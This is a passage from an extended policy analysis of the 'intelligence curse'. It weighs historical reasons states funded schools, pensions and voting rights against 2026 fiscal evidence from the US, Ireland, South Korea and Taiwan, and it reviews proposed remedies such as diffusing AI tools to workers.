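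Kananga's government also introduced a new tax, while AI would remove one that people had paid all their working lives. Taxpayers in rich countries have had generations to build parties, unions and newspapers that monitor public spending. Those organisations wouldn't disappear with income tax, although unions would weaken early because they depend on members with jobs.

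## Why states began to school, protect and enfranchise their people

Most of the schools, pensions and voting rights that AI might put at risk are between one and two centuries old, so governments' reasons for creating them are partly documented. If governments invest in people because people are productive, public schooling should have spread when employers began to need skilled workers, and old people, who produce little, should have received little government support.

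### Schools and the demand for skills

Galor and Moav (2006) make the best historical case for this view in *Das Human-Kapital*. They argue that factory owners wanted public schooling because machines were more profitable when the people running them could read, calculate and turn up on time. No owner would pay for it alone, since an educated worker could leave for a competitor, and most workers couldn't borrow to pay for their own schooling. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in the 1860s that manufacturers who set up schools would be doing it "in order that others may reap the benefit".

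In their model, society compares the return on spending the next 100 on machines with the return on spending it on schooling. Early in industrialisation, 100 spent on machines might return 120, while 100 spent on teaching raises wages by only 80, so nobody wants a school tax. As machines accumulate, each new one adds less and skilled workers become more useful. The government starts funding schools once the two returns are equal. The model also implies that if AI raised the return on machines and kept it above the return on schooling, the best school budget would fall back to zero.

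Rich and poor always agree on the school tax in this model, so it makes no difference who can vote. But this agreement depends on the assumption that machines and skills earn fixed shares of national income. Galor and Moav note that if machines could replace skills more easily than the model assumes, the poor would want a higher school tax than the rich. Trammell and Patel expect AI to let machines replace labour that easily. Rich and poor would then be in conflict over schooling, and the outcome would depend on who held political power.

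England partly fits this explanation. In 1841 fewer than 5% of working men had jobs that strictly required literacy, and the state spent very little on schools. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, British manufacturers dominated only 10 of the 90 classes of exhibits, and one juror reported that other countries had good industrial education while England had none. The Education Act of 1870 made the government responsible for universal elementary schooling. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870 and 74% in 1900.

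Galor and Moav argue that working-class voters can't have forced the 1870 Education Act on their employers, because they became the majority in most industrial counties only in 1884. But a reform in 1867 had already nearly doubled the electorate. W. E. Forster, the minister who introduced the 1870 bill, told Parliament that industrial prosperity depended on elementary education. In the same speech he said that, now that the people had political power, "we must not wait any longer to give them education".

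Galor and Moav's test uses the final vote on the Education Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. Members of Parliament (MPs) from counties with more skilled industry were more likely to support it. But the estimated effect fell by more than half, and was significant only at the 10% level, once Galor and Moav allowed for religion, region and party. Conservatives and their Unionist allies voted for the act by 198 to 3, while Liberals opposed it by 98 to 19, and much of the quarrel was about the Church of England's role in schools. Counties with more skilled industry also elected more Conservatives, so allowing for party may hide some of the effect. Even so, this is weak evidence that industrialists' need for skills drove the reform.

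The United States fits the theory poorly. Local communities paid for schools, and employers had little reason to help because educated workers could move to another county. Americans built the schools anyway, and enrolment in public secondary schools grew seventyfold between 1870 and 1950.

Elites who don't need skilled workers may oppose schooling. Frederick II of Prussia worried in 1779 that country people who learned too much would run off to the cities to become secretaries. Galor, Moav and Vollrath (2008), in *Inequality in Land Ownership, the Emergence of Human Capital Promoting Institutions*, found that concentrated land ownership held back education spending in the United States at the start of the twentieth century. This part of the history of schooling best supports the intelligence curse, because the owner of an AI company with few employees would be more like a landowner than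 a Victorian manufacturer.

However, this evidence supports a different version of the argument from the one about taxes. In these accounts, employers were the ones who gained from schooling, through their profits. Most British manual workers in 1870 earned too little to pay income tax, although they paid duties on drink and tobacco. Treasuries mostly did not expect to recover the cost of a school place from the pupil's later income tax until the twentieth century, so that motive can't explain why governments began to build schools.

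### Schools as a means of order

Pressure from voters can't explain why states began to provide primary schooling. Central governments in Europe and Latin America began to fund or regulate it about a century before their countries became democracies. Worldwide, countries that democratised had an average of 70% of children enrolled in primary school just before their first transition to democracy. Where most children were already in primary school, democracy tended to expand secondary schooling instead. Majorities seem to have voted for the schooling they still lacked, even while a poorer minority remained out of primary school.

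Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, argues that rulers built schools because they feared the masses. After a violent revolt, elites who had thought schools too expensive came to see them as a way to teach the next generation obedience. Using enrolment records from 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015, Paglayan estimates that a civil war raised primary enrolment by 11.2 percentage points in the long run, from about 20% before the war. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government concentrated its new schools in the provinces that had rebelled. Politicians' arguments at the time suggest that they wanted to improve the morals of the poor rather than placate the rebels with a useful service.

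Paglayan's 2024 book, *Raised to Obey*, extends the argument to food riots, peasant revolts and more recent conflicts. In *Mass Education Was Designed to Quash Critical Thinking*, Paglayan told Girardot that Massachusetts passed its first education law after Shays' Rebellion in the 1780s, and that Colombia expanded schooling after the civil conflict of 1948 to 1958. Pupils marched in lines, asked permission to speak and practised spelling with words such as "duty" and "order".

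There is good evidence that fear mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation. Enrolment eventually rose from 20% to nearly 100%, and a civil war accounts for about a seventh of that rise in the countries that had one. Matus (2025), in *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?*, a review of the book, objects that it leaves little room for teachers, parents and pupils. Czech-language schools under Austria-Hungary, for example, helped to revive Czech culture, which did not encourage obedience to Vienna. The two theories also conflict less than they first appear to, because Galor and Moav accept that religion and social control motivated the earliest school systems and claim only that the demand for skills drove the expansion of the later nineteenth century.

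A government that uses schools to keep order has a reason to fund them even if nobody's skills have economic value. That might keep schools open after AGI, but it wouldn't guarantee that pupils learned much. Paglayan says roughly a third of the world's children can't read a simple sentence after four years of schooling, and blames this partly on school systems designed to teach obedience. Cameras and drones might also keep order more cheaply than teachers.

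### The need for soldiers

Governments have also wanted healthy, literate and loyal soldiers. *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) uses 150 years of data for European countries and postwar data for a larger group of countries. Countries invested more in education when they faced military threats. Democracies invested less on average but responded more strongly to threats.

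The theory doesn't fit every case. France passed its first national primary education law in 1833, in peacetime. Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, the year the Seven Years' War ended, but Paglayan points out that Frederick II had approved a similar plan in 1754, before the war and after a series of peasant revolts.

Armies offer a partial test of what happens when a state needs fewer people. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage traced the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They concluded that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by letting governments move and feed millions of men. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, and the United States stopped in 1973.

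No rich democracy took the vote away from the men it no longer conscripted, and social spending in the average OECD country rose from about 15% of national output in 1980 to about 21% in 2024. If ordinary people had owed their rights mainly to their value as soldiers, those rights should have weakened when conscription ended. Taxes on the rich did change, with the top rate of American federal income tax falling from 94% at the end of the Second World War to 37% today. Scheve and Stasavage have argued elsewhere that mass conscription made heavy taxes on the rich seem fair, because poorer families were sending their sons to fight, but there are other possible explanations for the fall, including the greater ease of moving money abroad.

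This is encouraging, because a technology removed one of the main reasons states needed their people, and public services kept growing. But the same men still worked, paid tax and could strike. The decline of mass armies also took decades, and a few countries, including Sweden and Lithuania, have since brought conscription back.

### Why elites shared the vote

The right to vote spread slowly in Britain. About 12% of adult men could vote before the reform of 1832, 17% after it, 33% after 1867 and around 55% after 1884. From 1918, all adult men could vote, as could most women over 30.

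Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites in most Western countries extended the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. Britain's 1832 reform fits this account, since it followed serious riots in Bristol and Nottingham.

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, explain why elites might extend the vote without being threatened. Suppose 100 rich voters choose a government that has 100 to spend. A party can win by giving 51 of them nearly 2 each, which beats a rival's offer of sewers worth 1.5 to everyone. Nobody knows who will be among the 51, so each voter gets about 1 on average. If 1,000 people can vote, favours for a majority shrink to about 0.2 each, as in selectorate theory, and the party offering sewers wins. The original 100 voters therefore gain by letting 900 others vote, because each gets 1.5 instead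 of an average of about 1.

Lizzeri and Persico find that changes in public spending and party competition in nineteenth-century Britain fit their model. The wider franchise brought no large transfer of money from the elite to the new voters, which is hard to explain if the vote was a bribe to prevent revolution. But their account and the bribe account could each be right about different reforms. Party advantage also played a part, since the Whigs, who passed the 1832 reform, expected it to hurt their Tory opponents.

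If elites shared power because they feared revolt, an elite protected by surveillance and armed drones after AGI would no longer have that reason. If they shared it to get better government for themselves, they could still have a reason to do so even if ordinary people were neither dangerous nor productive. The rich in a Victorian city, for example, needed public sewers because they could catch cholera from their poorer neighbours. But very rich owners of AI might be able to buy clean water, medical care and security privately, and would then gain less from sharing the vote.

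### People who no longer work

Pensions are the hardest policy to explain as an investment made for financial return. In 1889, Germany introduced old-age pensions for workers who reached 70, funded by workers, employers and the state. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had banned socialist organisations a decade earlier and hoped that social insurance would win workers' loyalty. Britain's act of 1908 gave up to five shillings a week to poor people over 70, who had paid no contributions and would do little further work.

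Pensions now cost the average OECD country about 8% of national output. That is almost a quarter of what it collects in tax, and more than it spends on schools and universities. Old people also need more medical care. In 2020, people aged 65 and over made up 17% of the American population but accounted for 37% of spending on personal health care.

The economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin proposed in 1996 that pensions raise output by leading older, less productive workers to retire and make room for others. This could explain why many early schemes paid only people who had stopped working, but not why governments pay for hip replacements for people who retired twenty years ago.

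A better reply is that workers expect to become pensioners, so they will pay contributions more willingly, and demand less in wages, if they see the state keeping its promises to their parents. Cutting pensions would save money at once, but the government could lose the trust of everyone still at work. By this reasoning, today's pensioners are safe partly because the government wants to keep that trust. If AI took over most work, there would be no later generation of contributors to reassure, and the government would lose this reason to keep paying pensions as well as the contributions themselves.

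Pensioners also vote, and so do younger people who expect to grow old. Their votes would still protect pensioners after automation, as long as elections continued. But in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004), Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found little sign that democracy makes governments spend on the old. Democracies and dictatorships with similar incomes and populations had broadly similar economic and social policies, including spending on pensions and education. The clear differences were in how they treated political competition, with dictatorships more likely to use torture, censorship and the death penalty.

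Dictators may pay pensions because they fear unrest, or because old people's children would otherwise have to support them. In 2018, Vladimir Putin's government planned to raise the pension age for Russian women by eight years. After protests and a fall in Putin's popularity, it reduced the increase to five. So pensions could survive the end of democracy, although people who lost them could no longer protest safely.

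Pensions fit the political motive Drago and Laine describe much better than the financial one, because pensioners have always had votes, adult children who work, or the ability to cause trouble.

### Garfinkel's argument

In 2021, Ben Garfinkel combined several of these explanations into a forecast. States have existed for about 5,000 years and most have been dictatorships, while democracy has been common for only about two centuries. Other trends of that length have reversed, including the rise of democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe. Assuming that people and states still exist in a thousand years, Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than do now.

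The economic part of the argument starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's work. Landowning elites had good reason to fear democracy, because voters could easily divide up their estates. Industrial elites had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also gained from some policies that voters wanted, such as public schools. Refusing reform became more dangerous as people moved to cities, joined mass armies and worked in industries that a strike could paralyse.

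Like Carvalho, Garfinkel expects automation to end elites' fear of strikes and their need for educated workers. Elites might also have more to fear from voters, because a large class of people living on welfare could demand radical redistribution.

| Condition that may have helped democracy | What full automation would do | What the history suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Elites benefit from educated workers | Remove it | Probably helped schooling to expand, but many school systems began earlier |
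| States need mass armies | Remove it, if machines do the fighting | Armies shrank and established democracies survived |
| Strikes and revolts threaten elites | End strikes and perhaps make revolt harder | Unrest often came before reforms and new schools |
| Elites want better public services | Uncertain | A plausible reason for some British reforms |
| Voters can't easily divide up elite wealth | Could weaken it, because redistribution would disrupt production less | Little direct evidence |

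The 5,000-year record of dictatorship is less informative than it looks, because for most of that time rulers depended completely on the work of peasants, serfs and slaves, who got neither schools nor votes in return. Industrial workers had other advantages. They lived close together, could stop production and often had skills that an employer couldn't replace quickly. This supports Garfinkel's emphasis on leverage, but it counts against the simpler idea that states look after anyone whose work they need.

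Like the revolt model, the argument explains why an elite would refuse to create a democracy better than it explains why an elite would abolish one. Nearly all the nineteenth-century evidence is about whether to create one. Garfinkel's forecast may therefore be more worrying for people in today's dictatorships than for people in democracies.

### Whether institutions outlast their causes

Some institutions have long outlived their original purpose. Germany's pension system was created under an emperor to weaken socialism, and it has outlasted the empire, hyperinflation, Nazi rule and the division of the country. Paglayan finds that school curriculums also tend to outlast the governments that introduced them. People organise their lives around such institutions and defend them, whatever the founders' motives.

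The democratic city-states of ancient Greece lasted only a couple of centuries, and small states with democratic features tended to lose those features when they expanded or fell under the influence of larger states. This pattern is closer to Drago and Laine's worry about competition between states than to a ruler's calculation about whether to fund schools.

We can't tell from history which precedent applies to AGI. When democracies stopped needing conscripts, they still needed taxpayers, and when the threat of socialist revolution faded in Western Europe, governments still faced unions and voters. Automation could remove people's value as workers, soldiers and taxpayers within a lifetime, leaving them with only the vote for leverage that used to come from several sources.

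## What public finances show so far

If governments were starting to depend on AI instead of workers for revenue, the change should appear in national accounts and tax receipts before it appeared in schools or clinics. The United States is the best place to look because it has most of the leading AI companies and publishes detailed figures.

### How much AI adds to American growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI companies were buying a lot of equipment at the time. Citing the bureau's first estimate, Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment had grown at a rate of 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6%.

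Estimates of AI's contribution to growth differ mainly because so much of the equipment is imported. If an American company buys $100 million of chips made in Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million. Statisticians then subtract the same amount as imports, because the chips were not made in the United States, so the net effect on national output is zero. Using the first estimate, the economist James Hamilton found in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that imports reduced AI investment's big contribution to growth to a modest one. A month later, Menzie Chinn used the revised figures in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) and found that the investment and the imports roughly cancelled out.

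Some coverage went further and described AI as a drag on growth. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cited analysts who estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US growth. Calling this a drag is misleading because the same equipment had already raised investment or inventories by a similar amount. Part of the surge in imports was also temporary, because companies were importing early to avoid a 15% tariff on some chip materials starting 4 December.

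Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and all of AI's indirect effects. According to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026), rising share prices were driving consumer spending, which adds to growth. But data centres were also taking construction workers away from other projects, and investment in other kinds of building had been falling since the start of 2025. AI's share of growth could therefore be close to nothing or quite large, depending on which of these effects one counts.

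### Labour's falling share

Two official measures put the labour share at or near a record low.

| Measure | Period | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-farm businesses, including an estimate for the self-employed | Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| | Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| | Most of the years since 2010 | 54–57% |
| | First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| | Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Employees' pay and benefits, as a share of gross domestic income | Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

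The long-run figures for businesses come from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) and Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), which reported that the second-quarter figure was the lowest since the series began in 1947. The 49.6% figure comes from Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which also reported that 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. The headline of Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) is slightly wrong, because this measure leaves out what self-employed people earn.

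Most of the fall came before AI could have caused it. The business measure dropped by 13.4 percentage points between late 1960 and the second quarter of 2026. It was already at 57% or lower for most of the years after 2010, so at least nine of those points were lost long before companies began using chatbots, and AI can explain at most the remaining four or so. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reported that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's recent productivity gains also predate AI.

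The AI boom may have lowered labor's share of income without replacing many workers, because higher profits at chip and cloud companies reduce that share even if wages don't fall. A record low is therefore weak evidence that people's work is losing its value.

### The revenue test

Drago and Laine's test is whether a country's revenue is starting to look like an oil state's. Federal accounts show that revenue moved slightly the other way between the fiscal years ending in September 2024 and September 2025.

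| Share of US federal revenue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 49% | 51% |
| Payroll taxes | 35% | 33% |
| Corporate income tax | 11% | 9% |
| Customs duties | 2% | 4% |
| Other | 4% | 3% |

US corporate tax receipts fell by about 15%, from $530 billion to $452 billion, during an AI boom. This is probably mainly because a July 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a company makes $100 million in profit before deducting $60 million of chips. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would pay 21% tax on $88 million in the first year, or about $18.5 million. Under the new law, it pays 21% of $40 million, or $8.4 million. Its deductions will be smaller in later years, but only if it stops buying so many chips. A construction boom can therefore reduce AI companies' taxes for years.

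In the average OECD country, the corporate share of tax revenue rose from 11.5% in 2022 to 11.9% in 2023, while personal income tax and social contributions still supplied almost half. So neither the United States nor the average rich country shows the pattern that Drago and Laine are looking for. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a summary of research at the think tank RAND, Wenger (2026) estimated that taxes on labour still generate about two-thirds of US federal revenue. The 84% in the table is higher mainly because it includes income tax on investments and business profits.

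That gap also shows how the test could miss AI income. Engineers at AI companies owe personal income tax on shares they receive as pay, and founders owe it on their gains when they sell part of the company. The richest 1% of Californians usually pay around 40% of the state's income tax, much of it on gains of this kind. A government could come to rely heavily on AI fortunes while its accounts still seemed to show that it depended on its people's earnings.

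### Why faster growth may bring little extra tax

American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year, according to *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026), an Economist analysis reprinted by Hindustan Times. At the full federal rate of 21%, the extra earnings would yield about $250 billion, around 5% of federal revenue, but deductions reduce the actual amount. The Economist warned that governments may find taxes harder to collect even if growth speeds up.

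The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for Congress, expects US federal debt to rise from 101% of national output in 2026 to 175% thirty years later. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) adjusts that projection for several possible effects of AI, assuming that tax and spending laws stay the same.

| Extra productivity growth a year | Who gets the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years |
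|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 39% of national output |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, from both work and capital | 49% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from capital only | 49% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from both work and capital | 94% |

If all the gains go to capital, doubling the boost to growth brings the treasury no extra benefit. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects about $26 of each extra $100 that the richest fifth earn from a mixture of work and capital, but only $15 if it all comes from capital. They chose the lower rate partly because CBO puts the effective tax on income from new equipment at around 6%. They also allowed for tax evasion and for investors who delay selling shares. The 15% is a rough assumption, but the true rate would have to be much higher to change the direction of the result.

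The American study by Dynan and colleagues is almost certainly the source of an August report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Ученые из США предупредили о фискальных рисках развития ИИ* (2026). CNews' *Гарвард предупреждает* (2026) attributed the same findings to researchers at Harvard and the Brookings Institution, where the three economists work. Vesti.az's *ИИ может ударить по налоговым поступлениям и увеличить безработицу* described one scenario with three million fewer people in work and another in which 6% of workers lose their jobs. These fit the study's assumed falls of 2% and 6%, since 2% of the American workforce is a little over three million people. However, the study projects that faster growth would improve the federal budget, though by much less if the gains went to capital, which doesn't match the Russian headlines about collapsing tax receipts.

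Other forecasts agree that AI would help the budget only so much. Fortune (2026), reporting on Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026), explained that side effects of an AI boom could take back more than half of the savings it brought. One is that people would live longer and so cost more to support. The internet boom of the 1990s raised annual tax revenue by 2.2% of national output, and the benefit disappeared within a decade. Yale's Budget Lab expects extra revenue from rapid growth to be about half as large by 2030 in a less favourable case, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America’s debt?*

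In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect that nearly all income will eventually go to capital and that governments will rely increasingly on taxing what people spend. Later, AI systems might use most of the economy's output themselves, for example to build more computers. Taxing human spending would then raise too little, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly.

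If they are right, the corporate share of revenue could stay low through the first of these stages, and Drago and Laine's test would wrongly indicate that there was no problem. A government that relied on sales taxes would still want people to have money to spend. But because it collects the same tax whether they spend wages or dividends, it would have no financial reason to educate them unless education raised their spending.

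### Ireland's corporation tax

Ireland already gets a large part of its revenue from a few technology and drug companies. Its corporation tax receipts rose from €4.6 billion in 2014 to about €28 billion in 2024, or more than €5,000 for each resident. The 2024 figure excludes the back taxes, about €14 billion in total, that the European Union's highest court ordered Ireland to collect from Apple. Ten companies paid 57% of the 2024 total. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's budget watchdog, estimated that three paid 46%.

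Much of this money resembles the rents Beblawi described. Multinationals earn most of the profits from customers abroad and book them in Ireland partly for tax reasons, so the government receives far more than the companies' Irish operations would justify. The sums also depend on decisions by a few executives and foreign governments. The finance ministry has estimated that the country's recent budget surpluses would have been deficits without the windfall.

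Irish governments have spent much of the money on services. The health budget grew by half, from about €17 billion in 2019 to almost €26 billion in 2025, far outpacing prices. The state began giving free schoolbooks to primary pupils in 2023 and had extended the scheme to all secondary pupils by 2025. In 2021 the government adopted a rule limiting core spending growth to about 5% a year, but it then repeatedly exceeded that limit.

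Ireland saved less. In 2024 it set up a long-term savings fund, which is due to receive 0.8% of national output each year, and a smaller fund for infrastructure and climate projects. Together they held about €16 billion at the end of 2025, little more than half of one year's corporation tax. Ireland has reason to be careful because it relied on taxes from a property boom in the 2000s. When the boom ended in 2008, that revenue collapsed and the government cut public pay and services.

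Higher public spending does not always produce more services. The approved cost of a new national children's hospital in Dublin rose from just under €1 billion in 2017 to more than €2.2 billion, and the hospital was still not treating patients at the end of 2025. Caselli and Michaels found a similar gap between spending and services in Brazilian towns with oil, although large hospitals also run over budget in countries without windfalls.

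Ireland is good evidence that a rich democracy can spend a large corporate windfall on its people, but it is weaker evidence about AI because Irish people's work is still valuable. Income tax raised about €35 billion in 2024, more than corporation tax, and foreign companies chose Ireland partly for its educated workers. Neglecting schools would therefore put revenue from both taxes at risk.

### South Korea and Taiwan

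When American companies import chips, South Korea and Taiwan can tax the manufacturers' profits, but that income is unreliable. South Korea's corporate tax receipts fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024, mainly because the price of memory chips had collapsed. Samsung Electronics made an operating loss in 2023 and paid no South Korean corporate tax on that year's results. Demand for AI memory then brought South Korean chipmakers very large profits in 2025. Because companies settle much of their tax the following spring, most of the recovery in tax receipts came in 2026.

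Funding for South Korean schools rises and falls automatically with tax revenue. By law, local education authorities receive 20.79% of most national tax revenue, regardless of how many pupils they have. If a chipmaker pays an extra trillion won in tax, schools get about 200 billion of it, and no official has to calculate whether the state will recover the money from the pupils' future taxes. Finance ministry officials have complained about the rule because the number of children has been falling for years. California has a similar rule, which reserves roughly 40% of the state's general budget for schools and community colleges.

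Taiwan's tax receipts in 2024 were more than NT$500 billion above the budget forecast, partly because of company profits and share trading in the AI boom. In 2025, opposition parties that controlled the legislature pushed through a payment of NT$10,000 (about US$330) to every citizen over the government's objections, at a total cost of around NT$236 billion. This fits Boix's suggestion that voters may want cash more than training, but a single payment from an unexpected surplus is very different from a decision to stop funding schools. Taiwan's chip profits were even larger in 2025, and most of the tax on them was due in 2026.

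### Cuts with other explanations

Governments cut education and health care for many reasons, so a cut alone is poor evidence of the intelligence curse. Ordinary austerity happens when a government is short of money, and it usually affects services for pensioners as well as pupils. If governments depended less on people for revenue, one with plenty of money might cut training and schools while protecting spending that helps AI companies. Officials might also start to argue that educating people is no longer worth the money.

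The largest recent American cuts look like ordinary budget cuts. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the tax law of July 2025 will reduce federal spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, by about $900 billion over ten years. The federal government had a deficit of around $1.8 trillion that year, and Congress used the savings to pay for part of its tax cuts. The law will also require many adults to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep their insurance. A government that no longer cared whether people worked would be unlikely to choose that requirement, although opponents think its real purpose is to remove people from the programme.

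Legislators also show little sign of having thought about AI's effect on the return to public spending. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of CBO and one of Dynan's co-authors, told The Center Square that he had seen no evidence of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. Baker notes that spending by state and local governments, which run most American schools, was stagnating in the third quarter of 2026. These governments have to keep their operating budgets close to balance, so weak revenue could explain the stagnation as well as a weaker incentive to invest in citizens could.

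Governments could also neglect citizens less deliberately, through the rules that set public spending. In the first of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, debt falls by 39% of national output, with 30 points of that coming from programmes growing more slowly than the economy and only two from higher tax revenue. State pensions, for example, rise with prices rather than wages once people have retired. Spending that Congress sets each year, which includes defence and federal support for education, would shrink from 6.1% of national output in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. People might get somewhat better services than now but a smaller share of what the country could afford, without anyone having voted for cuts.

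In *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, Angelo (2026) reports that the Budget Lab concluded AI could fix the debt only if the government abandoned displaced workers. A government worried about debt might therefore neglect people to save money, even while the economy boomed.

Dynan and colleagues find that annual non-defence spending has shown no trend as a share of national output over the past six decades. Spending on state pensions and health care has grown, and other benefit programmes have shown no trend. The labour share of business income fell by more than ten percentage points over the same period. If governments adjusted their spending closely to the value of people's work, some decline in spending should have appeared by now. But workers still supplied most of the revenue throughout, so this history is evidence about a much smaller change than the one Drago and Laine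 describe.

### California's vote on a billionaire tax

Goldstein and Salib expect voters to tax the owners of AI if they need to. In November 2026, California voters rejected a tax on many of the people who have gained most from the boom so far. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on most of billionaires' wealth, including their shares in companies (Kaplow 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid 0.2% of their wealth a year in income tax from 2023 to 2025, so the proposed tax would have equalled about 25 years of those payments.

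Supporters wanted the money to replace federal funds for health care, food aid and schools. *California’s AI boom has made billionaires richer* (Resilience, 2026), an opinion article supporting the measure, argued that it would preserve health coverage for about 3.4 million people and that technology founders, executives and investors would pay nearly three-quarters of the tax. Opponents said it would drive wealthy people out of the state.

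California voters rejected Prop 40, the billionaire tax. Opponents had outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), and CBS News reported that the campaign broke the state's spending records for a tax measure. By late September, one opposing group had raised more than $156 million, including over $100 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

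Someone with $10 billion would have owed up to $500 million under the tax, so spending $20 million to oppose it would be worthwhile if that lowered its chance of passing by more than four percentage points. A patient who might lose health coverage has much more at stake personally but far less money to spend. California voters also passed Proposition 42, which billionaires had put on the ballot and which creates a new obstacle to future wealth taxes (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*).

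However, the same voters approved a tax on high incomes. *Tax the rich — sometimes* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026) describes the results of the five tax questions on the ballot as mixed signals. Californians were willing to tax the rich but not to let the state tax what people own. They may have thought a tax on wealth was riskier, or the advertising may have persuaded them. The result is evidence that very rich people can defend their wealth in a democracy, though not that they can block every tax. Most of the voters still had jobs, and they might vote differently if they had lost their incomes to AI. The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028.

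### What a test this early can detect

RAND researchers expect AI to displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, or at most about 1% a year. Some of the people affected will find other jobs. By comparison, corporate tax receipts fell by 15% in one year after a single change in the law. Even if the intelligence curse had begun, its effect on revenue could easily be hidden by the effects of tariffs, tax cuts, share prices and wars.

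The figures can also look like evidence of the curse when they have other causes. A record-low labour share, large cuts to health insurance and a victory for technology billionaires all fit the theory. But the labour share had been falling for decades, conservative governments wanted to cut Medicaid long before AI chatbots, and wealthy people have long campaigned against taxes.

Reassuring figures are inconclusive too, because Drago and Laine predict neglect only once AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people. Both they and their critics would expect Ireland to keep building clinics in 2026. Budgets also change slowly, because most of the money goes to staff and to benefits governments have already promised.

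An early effect would be easier to find in decisions whose benefits are many years away. A government that expected AI to replace accountants in the 2030s might stop funding new places on accountancy courses, though it would have no reason to close courses already under way. Total education spending would barely change for several years, while the number of publicly funded places in the subjects most exposed to AI could fall quickly. Such a fall could have other causes, since the government might be moving the money to nursing, or students might have lost interest in a subject before officials did.

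## Proposed remedies and the record of similar ones

Governments could prepare for a fall in the value of people's work before tax receipts show one. The main proposals would change one of four things:

| What would change | Typical proposals |
|---|---|
| Who gets the money | Taxes on AI or capital that pay for a basic income |
| Who owns AI | Public wealth funds and individual shareholdings |
| How productive people remain | AI tools that assist workers, and subsidies for education |
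| How far citizens control the government | Limits on campaign money, faster courts, stronger local government |

Only the proposals about productivity are meant to preserve a government's financial reason to invest in people. The others would give people money, property or political power to protect them if that reason disappeared.

### Drago and Laine's programme

*The Intelligence Curse* ends with a three-part programme: avert, diffuse and democratize. Drago and Laine want to avert AI catastrophes partly because they expect governments to seize too much power after one. If someone used AI to engineer a pandemic, a frightened public might let the government take over every AI laboratory. They would rather fund defences that don't require control over AI itself, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and rewriting insecure software.

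These defences would be worth having even if the intelligence curse never happened. They also matter for the second part of the programme, because spreading powerful AI widely gives more people the means to do harm.

Drago and Laine use "diffusion" to mean developing tools that make workers more productive instead of agents that do the whole job. They suggest better interfaces, open-source models, and easy ways for small firms to adapt models to their own knowledge. They imagine that each person will eventually have an AI agent that shares their judgement and tastes and earns them an income, which the state would tax as the person's own. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

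The main objection is that tools may not keep people economically useful for long. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract, and its mistakes cost the client $30 on average. A lawyer who charges $25 to catch them all is worth hiring. Once a better system's mistakes cost only $5, the lawyer is worth hiring only if new tools cut the price of checking below $5. Similarly, in the 2000s, chess players working with computers could beat computers playing alone, but the human partner added less and less as the programs improved.

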